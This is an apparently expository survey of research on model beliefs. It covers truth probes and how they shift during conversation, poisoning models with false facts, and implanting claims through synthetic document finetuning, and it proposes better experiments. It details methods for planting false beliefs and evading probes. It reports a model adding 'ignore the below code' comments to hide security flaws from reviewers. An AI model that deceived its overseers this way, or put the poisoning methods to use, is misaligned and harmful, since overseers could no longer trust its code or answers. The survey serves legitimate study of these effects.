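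To test for causation, the researchers repeatedly added an activation that encoded the unchosen answer while the model reasoned. On the factual questions, this moved the logit gap the intended way in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the direction. Any such movement counted as a success, even if the answer stayed the same, so chance is 50%. The result shows that these activations influence the answer. But the researchers chose the added activation because it makes the model produce a particular name, and it could raise that name's logit without changing any belief about France.

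A last experiment tested whether the models could detect their own scores. The models saw 30 questions labelled low, middle or high, without being told what the labels meant. They then predicted the label for new factual questions with 42% to 54% accuracy (chance is 33%). When the researchers added an activation encoding the false answer, without changing the question, Gemma's predictions of a high score for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. This suggests some, though fairly weak, access to the internal state.

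### How conversation history holds behaviour in place

In all these experiments, the model answered one question and stopped. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether a model's behaviour on one question carries over to the next. For each model and data set, they simulated 100 conversations using existing questions, with consecutive questions on similar topics. They looked at hallucination (here, any wrong answer), refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user).

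The first measure adds two probabilities: that a model showing the behaviour will show it again on the next turn, and that a model not showing it will continue not to. If the last turn made no difference, the sum would be 1. For three open models, the sum averaged 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of harmful requests, which test refusal. For sycophancy, it averaged 1.33 when the user suggested the right answer and 1.14 when the user suggested the wrong one. For hallucination, it averaged 1.12 and 1.13.

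The second measure is the angle between the average activation when the behaviour is present and the average when it is absent. This angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.78 across the models and data sets. When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its activation turned only 77% of the full angle on average. Simhi and colleagues interpret this as a geometric trap, in which a wide gap between two states makes it hard for the model to leave the one it is in.

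The similarity of neighbouring questions is a simpler explanation that would account for some of the persistence. Even if a model ignored the conversation, it would get several questions in a row wrong on a topic it knows little about, and it would refuse several similar harmful requests in a row. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions. They take this as a sign that carryover needs a coherent conversation, but we would expect the same result if the similarity of neighbouring questions were responsible.

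They ran a better test on Llama-3.1-8B that kept the question the same and varied only whether the model had shown the behaviour in the previous turn. The two probabilities add up to 1.03 on both sets of factual questions, 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal, and 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy. These figures come from one model and a smaller set of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the averages above. Still, they suggest that history has a real effect, and that for refusal it is much smaller than the main results imply.

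The angle doesn't seem to cause the persistence either. When the researchers shuffled the topics, the angles stayed about the same but the persistence nearly vanished, so a wide angle between two states isn't enough to keep a model in one of them. The correlation may mostly reflect differences between kinds of behaviour, with refusal high on both measures and hallucination low on both.

For hallucination, one wrong answer made another only slightly more likely. This weak result matters most for the question of belief, because hallucination is the only one of the three behaviours that consists of getting facts wrong. Refusing and agreeing are ways of responding to a user, and a model can keep doing either without any change in what it takes to be true.

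### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

A conversation can affect a model's truth direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They supplied both answers to each question and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they calculated the margin, which is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, and then added up the margins.

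They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After this instruction and a couple of examples, the margin turned negative, meaning the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The direction evidently tracked the answer that suited the conversation, which is normally the true one.

To remove this effect, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data. The new direction could separate true from false answers with or without the opposite-day prompt. They then fed the model scripts of two earlier conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. As the conversations went on, the margin for basic science questions stayed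 roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative.

As an invented example, suppose the question is whether the model is a god. Before the chakra conversation, the probe scores "No" at +3 and "Yes" at −2, a margin of +5. Afterwards it scores "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +2, so the margin reverses to −3. Raising every score equally could not cause this reversal, because it would leave the margin unchanged. The whole direction did not reverse either, since the results for science questions stayed stable.

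A script from another model and a live conversation with Gemma about consciousness both produced the effect, so it didn't depend on whether Gemma had written the replies. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the sides alternated. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the conversation cues a role and that the activations change as the model plays it. This fits the swings during the argument better than belief change does, because a reader being persuaded would not normally switch sides with each speaker. It also fits the weak effect of the story, which attributes no statements to the model. On this reading, the direction represents what is true for the character who is speaking. A probe trained outside the conversation can't separate that from what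 the model takes to be true, because the two coincide in ordinary use.

The right answers to the consciousness questions are also in dispute, which is less of a problem for the chakra conversation. For either topic, it would help to add questions about things the conversation mentions but does not contradict. If the margin for those questions stayed positive, the change would be specific to the claims made in the conversation. If it fell too, the probe might just be less reliable on any subject under discussion.

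Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A truth direction that researchers validated on short prompts may therefore be unreliable after a long prompt, both as a measurement and as a way to change behaviour.

### What "stable" can mean for a state that depends on the prompt

In Hu and colleagues' theorem, stability means that activations are nearly the same across prompts of different lengths. For example, a model that reads 1,001 copies of a text ends up with nearly the same activation as one that reads 1,000. Simhi and colleagues use "stability" to mean that behaviour persists from one turn to the next. In both cases, the state lasts only while the text that caused it stays in the prompt.

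Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept this limit and treat changes in belief as confined to a single context. A state's short life doesn't by itself rule it out as a belief, since people also form beliefs that they drop within the hour. A bigger problem is that the model's state still depends on text it can attend to, whereas a person can keep a belief after putting the newspaper down. Experiments that use only prompts can't show whether the model holds a belief or is drawing on the text in its context.

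Researchers can, however, test how the state responds to new text in the same prompt, such as a change of subject or a quotation from the official rules of hockey. The swings in the consciousness argument suggest that the state follows whoever spoke last. Hu and colleagues' theorem points to the opposite failure, in which new text has too little effect. A correction placed after the copies counts as non-repeated text, so its share of attention also falls towards zero as the number of copies grows. In the limit, the model would ignore even a good correction, apart from any effect of the last token.

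An experiment could test whether a similar effect occurs at realistic lengths. It would place the same correction, quoted from the rules, after one copy of the false claim, after 1,000 copies, and after one copy plus enough unrelated text to match the length of the 1,000. A model that was weighing evidence should accept the correction equally often in all three cases. If it accepted the correction less often only after the 1,000 copies, its apparent firmness would come from the amount of repeated text and should not be called conviction.

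## Repeated false statements in continued training

False claims in training data, unlike those in a prompt, can change a model's later answers. Churina and colleagues used continual pre-training to find out how much false text it takes to override a fact a model has already learned.

The researchers chose 52 uncontroversial facts and paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one. For example, Marseille replaced Paris as the capital of France, and the *Lusitania* replaced the *Titanic* as the "unsinkable" ship that sank on its maiden voyage. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on short texts about these facts, of which 10, 50, 90 or 100% gave the wrong answer and the rest gave the right one. When half the texts were wrong, a model read about as many texts in which hockey players hit a ball as texts in which they hit a puck.

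### How much false text it took

The table shows the share of false answers for each model. For the 3B model at the end of training, it also shows the average last-layer logit of the true answer minus that of the false one.

| False share of training text | False answers | Average difference, 3B model | Difference expected from frequency alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
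| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 | no lower limit |

According to the abstract of the February 2026 version of *Layer of Truth*, "moderate poisoning (50-100%)" flips over 55% of responses. This is correct for 90% and 100% poisoning, but at 50% the results show only about half as many false answers.

For rough comparison, the last column gives log((1 − *q*)/*q*), where *q* is the false share. A model would show this difference if it had learned only how often each answer follows the question. The measured differences fall in the same order and are within about two and a half points of these values wherever they are finite. The match can't be exact, because the models knew the facts beforehand and the test questions aren't worded like the training texts. But a system that only predicts what such texts usually say, without judging which answer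 is true, would produce a similar curve.

Churina and colleagues describe the 10% result as resistance to corruption, but nine out of ten texts in that run taught the model the right answer. The model may have resisted the false texts, or it may have favored the right answer only because the true texts outnumbered them.

Results varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. At 100%, the median difference was −9.75 and the standard deviation about 6, so the truth was still favoured on some questions, while the falsehood was strongly favoured on more than half. An earlier version of the paper reports that training easily changed answers about general facts, such as which animal runs fastest, but did not change the answer about the year of a great influenza epidemic. Churina and colleagues suggest that specialised or dated knowledge is harder to overwrite. The choice of false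 answer might matter as much, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

### What the ambiguous answers show

Churina and colleagues class a response as ambiguous if it gives neither the true answer nor the planted false one. With 10% false text, 64% of the 3B model's responses were correct, 8% were false and 28% were ambiguous. According to the 2026 abstract, the ambiguous share stayed nearly the same as the amount of false text increased, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. This is some of the study's best evidence for replacement, because training that merely disrupted the model should have produced more ambiguous responses.

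It is weaker evidence that the models were confident, because the ambiguous class combines evasions, partly correct answers and replies on another subject, and does not reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer. In the earlier version, the 3B model's ambiguous share instead fell from 35% at a 10% dose to 15% at 100%, which that version interprets as a sign that the model decisively adopted the false claims. The probability of each false answer would measure confidence more directly than either pattern.

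### How sudden the flips were

Answers often flipped from right at one checkpoint to wrong at the next. But a gradual change can look abrupt if researchers record only which answer scores higher. If the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's falls steadily from +3 to −3, the recorded answer flips suddenly when the difference passes zero.

In the 3B model trained only on false text, the average difference was +0.5 at step 100, −4.8 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at step 11,610. Most of the fall came in the first tenth of training. Three measurements are too few to show whether it was gradual or sudden, and according to the earlier version, the saved checkpoints missed the exact point at which answers changed. The "early" checkpoint also differed between doses. It was step 100 for the run on 100% false text, step 1,165 for the 50% run and step 1,131 for the 10% run.

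The paper's figures conflict, so steps are hard to convert into an amount of text. It equates 1,000 steps with 100,000 tokens, but each step processed four sequences of up to 256 tokens, which comes to up to about a million tokens in 1,000 steps. Padding (empty space after short texts) doesn't explain the gap, because 100 tokens per step would leave 25 for each text, and even a short social media caption among the sample hockey texts has 27 words.

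Counting sequences avoids the conflict. A run of 11,600 steps contains about 46,000 sequences. If each sequence held one text, the model was trained on about 890 false texts per fact at a dose of 100% and about 90 at 10%. By step 100 of an all-false run, it had been trained on about eight per fact, and the 7B model was already giving 25 as the product of 5 and 6. These counts would be higher if the researchers packed several texts into a sequence.

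The number of texts needed to flip a fact also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. In the earlier version, runs with a rate of 0.000005 made less progress in one pass through the texts than runs with a rate of 0.0005. The project's 2025 conference abstract proposed measuring a flip threshold, the minimum exposure that overturns a fact, and reported that flips occur with "minimal poisoned exposure". Any such threshold would apply only to the fact, model and training recipe tested.

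### Where the answer changed inside the model

In the 36-layer 3B model, the logit lens showed most of the change in layers 29 to 36. Churina and colleagues conclude that the poisoned model retrieves the right fact and keeps it through most of the layers, then loses it near the end.

The averages don't support this account of the middle layers. In the healthy comparison, the step-100 checkpoint of the all-false run, the average difference in those layers peaked at +0.54, with a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 6 across questions. So the lens showed hardly any average preference for the truth there, which leaves little for the poisoned model to have preserved. The lens may be unable to detect the answer before the late layers in either model. If so, the reversal would seem to start in the late layers regardless of where training had changed the weights.

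By the end of the all-false run, scores had changed by about one point or less in the middle layers and by nearly eight in the last layer. The paper reports a last-layer change of about 16, but that is for the cheetah question alone, which went from +4.5 to −11.5. The layer at which the poisoned model's preference reversed also varied by question. Its preference for "zebra" over "okapi" reversed at layer 9, while its preference for "cheetah" over "tiger" lasted until about layer 28.

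The similarity score from centred kernel alignment fell most in the earliest and last layers, and the drop in the earliest layers was largest in the all-false run. This is in tension with the conclusion that poisoning leaves early processing intact, though the early layers may only have adapted to the style of the new texts.

Patching clean activations into the poisoned model restored the preference for the true answer in at most 56.8% of poisoned cases. This seems low, given how directly late-layer activations carry the clean model's answer. The clean model may be partly responsible, since an early checkpoint such as step 100 of the all-false run, with an average difference of only +0.5, would have had some wrong answers that patching could transfer. In the 0.5B model, patching raised the difference most for questions where it had been lowest (a correlation of −0.58 over the 52 questions),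 as expected if the patch pulled every question towards the clean model's value.

The abstract describes the false beliefs as "partially reversible" based on this evidence. But patching affects only one run of the model and doesn't change its weights. Further training on true text would be a more practical test of reversibility, and the 2025 abstract listed reversal through such training among the things to measure.

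### Did the false claims replace beliefs?

A replaced belief should affect more than the answer to one question. The researchers asked a model the hockey question in ten wordings and, for each wording, published its reply at the first checkpoint where they counted the answer as flipped. Only five of the ten replies mention a ball. In three others, the model described or named a disc when asked to complete a sentence, answer in one word or say what the object is called today. In the multiple-choice version, it picked "the disc" from a list that also included "ball".

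That makes four discs. The remaining reply, to a request for structured data, was "done and dusted. Time to celebrate." Some of these prompts were unreliable even before the extra training, when the model answered the multiple-choice question with "hockey stick" and the request for structured data with 42. The list shows that training changed the model's replies, but half of the changes were not to the planted claim.

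The researchers also showed the models the false answers they had given and asked them to explain those answers. Early checkpoints often produced fluent explanations. The 7B model wrote that helium's atomic number is 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". Churina and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had absorbed the false facts, but the prompt presented the false answer as a given, and a model that had not been trained on the false statements might justify it too. Running the same test on the original models would show how much the training contributes to these explanations.

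The explanations suggest a narrower change. The 3B model wrote that the White Star Line built the *Lusitania* and that the ship sank on its first voyage in 1912, killing more than 1,500 people. Apart from the name, this is mostly an account of the *Titanic*. The real *Lusitania* belonged to Cunard, and a German submarine sank it in 1915. The model also called the okapi a member of the giraffe family, although the question had asked for a relative of the horse. In both cases, training seems to have attached a new name to an old description without changing the rest of the model's knowledge to match.

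In later explanations, the models failed to justify the false statements. The 3B model responded to a prompt to justify Marseille as the capital of France with a request for advice on where to stay there, and the 7B model justified 5 × 6 = 25 by repeating the equation. Churina and colleagues report that these failures occurred mostly after step 1,000, but two of their five examples come from step 300, the same checkpoint as the helium explanation. They argue that the models kept the false beliefs but lost the ability to explain them. However, the prompt already contained the false answer, so repeating it is weak evidence that a belief survived.

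Some of the damage to general abilities also seems not to depend on false claims. A 3B model trained without them lost about as much on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, as the poisoned models of its size. The lowest scores of the four poisoned 3B models were all between 35% and 36%, whether 10% or 100% of their training text was false. The most likely cause is long training on a narrow set of short texts, which all the runs had in common.

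The 7B models improved from 47% to between 73% and 81% on a set of logic problems, which the researchers attribute to less interference from meaning. However, the control run without false claims used a 3B model, and the 3B models trained on false claims got slightly worse at logic. Linking the improvement to the false claims would require a 7B control.

The false answers transferred less well to questions in Russian. If a model had come to believe that hockey players use a ball, the language of the question should matter less than if it had only learned a string of English words. But small models may also transfer true facts imperfectly, so a fair test would compare the false statements with new true facts learned from the same kind of English text.

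The results show that training can make a small model prefer a chosen false answer to a fact it had learned, often in more than one wording. They don't show that the model's other answers came to depend on the false claim instead of the old fact.

### Dose in *Social Priors*

*Social Priors* (October 2026) tests the effect of dose under quite different conditions. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on long synthetic documents, such as news articles and policy briefs, that describe most users of AI assistants as out to exploit others. They varied the share of these documents in the training data and filled the rest with ordinary web text, keeping the training budget at 1,299 steps and about 42.6 million tokens.

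The researchers scored belief with 30 questions that let the model endorse or reject the claims. The original model endorsed the antisocial picture on 6.7% of them, and a model trained only on web text did so on 13.3%. Endorsement rose to 64.4% when antisocial documents made up 1% of training tokens, and to 97.8% when they made up all of the training text. Each figure for a trained model is an average over three runs.

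In this study, 1% of the training text was enough to have a large effect, while 10% had little effect in the hockey study. One likely reason is that the other texts in the hockey study contradicted the false claim, while most web text contains nothing about the motives of people who use AI assistants. The models here were also larger, and a claim about strangers' motives is easier to accept than a wrong capital for France. Percentages of training text are therefore not comparable across studies unless the rest of the text is comparable too.

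Older work on data poisoning also suggests that researchers should report the number of false statements as well as their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples, so the share needed shrinks as the training set grows. That result concerns planted attacks, though, and may not hold for a claim that competes with a well-known fact.

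*Social Priors* estimates the count with a formula:

presentations = steps × 32,768 × (distinct antisocial documents / total tokens in the data set)

In the formula, 32,768 is the number of tokens processed in each step. The table applies the formula to the final checkpoint. It uses an assumed average of about 1,180 tokens per antisocial document, based on the reported size of the full collection.

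| Antisocial share of tokens | Distinct documents | Presentations | Presentations per document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | about 12 | about 36 | 3 |
| 1% | about 120 | about 360 | 3 |
| 10% | about 1,200 | about 3,600 | 3 |
| 100% | 12,358 | about 36,000 | 3 |

The model read each document about three times at every dose. Larger doses had more presentations only because they had more documents, so comparing the final models can't separate the effect of more presentations from the effect of more documents. The researchers warn of this and add that a larger dose also reduces the amount of ordinary text.

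The checkpoints could separate the effects of rereading and new documents a little better. There are eight, including steps 433, 866 and 1,299, roughly the ends of the first, second and third passes. After step 433, the model saw few new documents, so a further rise in endorsement would come mostly from rereading. This comparison is still imperfect, because rereading also means more training overall, and the learning rate falls during the run.

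### From endorsement to internal signals and behaviour

The study also used a truth probe, which the researchers fitted to the original model using statements about cities and Spanish-English translations, then applied unchanged to the trained models. In each trained model, the probe scored that model's training claims as truer than the rival claims, and the pattern held when the researchers negated the claims.

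The rival claims were necessary because unrelated training can also raise probe scores, as in the invented example about Chicago. In a control, two further models read emotional stories about good or bad luck, with no claims about AI users. The average probe score for antisocial claims rose from 11 in the original model to between 20 and 22, and scores for the other claims rose from about 24 to between 28 and 34.

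The antisocial model's behaviour partly supports the idea that it holds beliefs. In a trust game, it could send up to $10 to another player, who received three times the amount sent and could return some of it. When the record showed ten exchanges in which little money came back, the model sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Distrust of people can explain this difference, unlike general stinginess.

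Other choices don't fit a single belief about how people behave. After ten fair exchanges with an AI-assistant user, a model trained on documents about kind users sent $8.6, while one trained on documents about exploitative users sent $3.7. Both expected nearly the same return, about $15, so the expected return alone can't explain the gap. The model trained on exploitative users may have learned to act like them as well as to expect exploitation from others.

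A rewritten version of the antisocial collection omits most descriptions of how assistants behave. At 1% of tokens, both versions produced 64.4% endorsement, but models sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 after training on the original and $5.41 after training on the rewritten version. Models with the same level of stated belief can therefore act differently, and how endorsement changes with dose may not predict how behaviour does.

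### Separating repetitions from distinct documents

Neither study isolates the effect of repetition. The hockey texts had undergone "aggressive deduplication", according to the 2025 abstract, and training was set to go through the collection about once. Those models were mostly trained on different wordings of the same claim, which is closer to hearing it from many people than to rereading one sentence.

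Suppose *D* is the number of distinct documents that make a claim and *R* is how often each appears. Researchers could fit:

logit(endorsement) = *a* + *b* log *R* + *c* log *D*

If only total presentations matter, *b* and *c* should be equal, because log *R* + log *D* is the logarithm of the total. If variety adds something, *c* should be larger than *b*. If rereading has no effect, *b* should be zero. *b* can't be estimated from the final models in *Social Priors*, because *R* was about 3 at every dose.

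An experiment that can estimate both has to vary them independently:

| Distinct documents | Times each appears | Total presentations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Comparing the rows that all have 1,000 total presentations shows the effect of variety, and comparing the rows that all have 10 documents shows the effect of rereading.

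Researchers could test every row of the table with one model by randomly assigning different claims to each row. All the claims would then share the same number of training steps, learning rate and background text. Because a model's answers change more easily for some facts than for others, each row needs many claims, and the assignments should rotate across several training runs. The documents should be equally long and spread evenly through training, so that no row benefits from more recent exposure. In the main experiment, the background text should not mention the claims. A second version could include a fixed number of contradictions to test how much they change the result.

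The test questions should use wording that appears in none of the documents. Otherwise, repeating a single document might seem ineffective only because the questions don't resemble it. Some questions should ask for a decision that depends on the claim, such as what equipment to pack for a hockey match. Testing again after further training on unrelated text would show whether variety in the documents affects how long the change lasts.

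Even a clear advantage for distinct documents would leave two possible explanations. Different wording may help a model connect the claim with more kinds of question, or separate reports may act like independent evidence. To test these explanations, researchers could write 100 differently worded documents that all cite the same report and compare their effect with that of 100 that each cite a different one. If the two sets had the same effect, the advantage would come from wording. If the set citing different reports had a larger effect, the model would be responding to apparent agreement between sources.

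## Implanting a claim through thousands of varied documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of documents that present a false claim as fact and describe its history, the reasons for it and its consequences. If a model can acquire a false belief from text, this method should be more likely to produce one than the hockey study's method, which planted a wrong answer to a question.

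### How the method works

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described the method in April 2025 and ran the first broad set of tests. Six months later, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined it and tested it harder. Both groups planted the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). The refined version has six steps:

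1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. It has to deal with side effects. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the text may need to explain why a year is still the same length.
2. A language model lists the kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
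3. It turns each kind into specific ideas and writes full documents from them.
4. It criticises and rewrites each document to remove contradictions and leftover placeholders.
5. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
6. They train a finished chat model to predict the next token throughout this mixture, except in the tag itself.

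The tag and the web pages are meant to keep the model from bringing up the claim anywhere. Training on the documents alone teaches it to do so, because many of them mention the claim right away. With the tag, the model can learn that this kind of text follows the tag, while still learning what the text contains.

### The first results

Wang and colleagues planted 12 false claims, mostly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Four were about events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that a Jeju Air flight landed safely in December 2024 (it crashed, killing 179 people). Four were about earlier events. The researchers call the other four egregiously false. These include the cake claim and the inverse cube law.

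The tests included multiple-choice and open questions, and a second model judged the open answers. In the hardest test, called Context Comparison in the later study, the model was given full descriptions of the true and false worlds and had to work out which was more likely.

On the multiple-choice questions, trained models favoured the planted claims in every category, but their Context Comparison scores fell as the claims became less plausible. Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem but rejected the law after reading both descriptions.

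Another experiment shows that a model can act on a claim it does not endorse, so even an action that depends on a claim is not conclusive evidence of belief. The researchers planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then told the model to hide security flaws in its code. It sometimes added such comments, apparently to keep reviewers away from the flaws, although its Context Comparison score for this claim was near zero. Stating the claim in the prompt, without any training, had the same effect.

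The planted claims did not weaken when Wang and colleagues trained the models further on mathematical reasoning.

### Belief depth and the rival methods

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how far a planted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps the claim under scrutiny and challenge (robustness), and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent true statements.

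They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each run used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The claims fall into four groups.

| Group | Example of a planted claim | What it contradicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
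| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

They compared SDF with two other ways of changing what a model says, prompting and direct editing of its weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question) for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that did best on Context Comparison. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model's representation of a subject leads to a new object. For example, the edit is meant to make the model complete "the optimal temperature for cake baking is" with 450°F instead of 350°F.

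AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. It makes short edits that link a subject to an object, so the researchers had to split each universe context into single sentences. They report that sentences with enough context to be clear were often too long for a clean edit. Its failure shows that many small edits don't produce a coherent story, but leaves open whether editing weights in other ways can change a belief.

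### From cake temperatures to oven budgets

The tests of generality ask for things that should change if the model takes the claim to be true. For cakes, they look like this:

| Test | The model's task | Why the claim matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven, or a web page with a baking recipe | The code or recipe has to include a temperature |
| Causal implication | Advise on heat safety in commercial bakery kitchens | Hotter ovens call for different precautions |
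| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from guessed quantities) | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | Running an oven hotter may shorten its life |

SDF models used the planted claims consistently in the downstream tasks, except for egregious claims. The claims also affected answers to less direct questions. This effect was much broader than in the hockey model, which answered "ball" but went on describing a disc. Answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean favoured the planted claims as much as answers in English did, although all the documents were in English.

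Prompted models also did well on the tests of generality. A model can apply a claim widely because it was prompted to, so generality alone can't show that training has changed a belief.

The scoring also has weaknesses. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer better fitted the planted claim or the truth, and the researchers dropped answers it found ambiguous. If 30 out of 100 answers fitted the false claim, 10 fitted the truth and 60 were ambiguous, the reported rate would be 75%, although fewer than a third of the answers supported the claim. Refusals raise a similar problem. When asked open questions about events after the knowledge cutoff, models declined to answer about 50% of them before SDF and 20% after it. Reporting the share of dropped answers next to each score would fix this.

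A judge can also mistake mentioning a claim for using it. One planted claim is that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The Fermi question for this claim was to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. In the published answers, the prompted model cited the invented effect as a reason for growing interest in such programmes and estimated $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit didn't mention the effect and estimated $23.4 million. The SDF model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. Only the SDF model's figure is clearly different, and one answer from each model can't show that the claim caused the difference. Comparing estimates over many runs would be a stricter test than judging which story an answer fits.

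Mentions need to be interpreted with particular care because SDF makes a claim more prominent in the model as well as more credible. After training on false documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might bring it up when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. The tag and the web pages made such off-topic mentions less common but did not eliminate them. The researchers also told models that they had recently learned something and asked what it was. The models named the planted subject about equally often whether the question described the information as true or false, so their answers reflected the subject's prominence, regardless of its truth.

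### Scrutiny, debate and longer reasoning

The robustness tests show a clearer difference between SDF and prompting. In one test, a system prompt told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the error in a passage that supported the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim in a four-turn debate.

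Prompted models often stopped asserting the claim under this pressure, while SDF models mostly kept asserting it unless it was egregiously false. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

How impressive this is depends on how good the challenge was. One planted claim was that Kansas voters narrowly passed an amendment in August 2022 that removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In fact, they rejected it, with 59% voting against. In the published debate, the opponent never mentions the real result. It argues that a win of 52% to 48% could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, a poor argument that a well-informed person defending a true claim would also reject. The prompted model eventually conceded to similar arguments that its account was "problematic", so the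 test does detect a difference between the methods. We can infer less from it about how an SDF model would respond to good evidence.

A separate experiment gave the model better evidence, using a simulated web search that returned a full description of the true world. This substantially reduced the model's belief in the planted claims. But when the search returned the false description to a model that had not been trained on the planted documents, that model moved towards the falsehood by a comparable amount for most kinds of claim. The correction may have worked because models accept search results whether or not they are right.

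To test the effect of longer reasoning, the researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, or as if it had a full working day, and in one version they forced it to reason for a set number of tokens. Up to about 1,200 tokens, extra reasoning had almost no effect on whether the model stood by the claims, and beyond that the model mostly repeated itself. In one answer about baking cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on the planted figure of 450°F.

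The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, counting switches in either direction. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training does not teach models to question facts they hold firmly. If so, keeping an answer through a long chain of reasoning is weak evidence that the model holds it deeply, since it would keep a shallow answer for the same reason.

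### Could the model be pretending?

Several of these tests can give a high score to a model that clearly doesn't believe the claim. Wang and colleagues found that putting a plausible false claim in the system prompt worked at least as well as SDF on their tests. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model scored well on the open questions and on multiple-choice questions that offered both the claim and the truth.

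It is reasonable to take a model's answers to straightforward questions at face value in ordinary use. There is less reason to do so with an SDF model, even though nobody told it to pretend, if researchers keep adjusting the method until the scores rise. The method may end up teaching the model to play along. A model that recognises the documents as false could learn from them that it is supposed to talk as if cakes bake at 450°F.

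Two tests gave evidence against this explanation. When the researchers told the models to scrutinise their reasoning, the model instructed to pretend did badly, while the SDF models did almost as well as before. The researchers then created situations in which a false answer would cause real harm, so that pretending would conflict with the model's training to avoid harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the model instructed to pretend dropped the falsehood much more often than the SDF model did.

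For the third result, the researchers trained a model to pretend, using conversations in which the system prompt described the claim as false and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed that prompt and asked normal questions, the model no longer asserted the claim. Pretence learned under an instruction can therefore depend on that instruction, whereas SDF changed the model's ordinary answers.

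For plausible claims, this makes deliberate role-play an unlikely explanation. The evidence against role-play is weaker for egregious claims, because SDF models often reject them under scrutiny, much as a role-playing model would. The harm test is easier to interpret when a model gives the false answer than when it withholds that answer, because safety training can make a model refuse at the mention of something dangerous, regardless of what it believes.

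### Why one kind of probe passes what another catches

Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe. They trained it by logistic regression on layer 35 of the edited model, using 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. They then tested the probe on pairs of statements, such as one giving the baking temperature as 350°F and another giving it as 450°F. A planted claim passed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

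Most claims implanted through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) passed the probe test, except the most egregious ones. Most claims given to the model in its prompt also passed, so this probe can't distinguish a belief stored in the weights from a story the model is following.

For a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, labelling each statement by whether it was actually true, and tested it on the one left out. They call this adversarial probing because they are searching for any direction that exposes planted falsehoods while still classifying ordinary statements correctly.

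An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how the probes can classify the same statement differently. The first number is high for statements the model treats as true. The second reflects how ordinary or surprising a statement sounds. The standard probe uses only the first number, since the second doesn't help classify general-knowledge statements. The adversarial probe adds the two. Both probes classify a statement as true if its score is above 1.

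| Statement | Activation | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary truth | (2, 0) | 2, true | 2, true |
| An ordinary falsehood | (0, 0) | 0, false | 0, false |
| "Cakes bake at 450°F", after SDF | (2, −2) | 2, true | 0, false |
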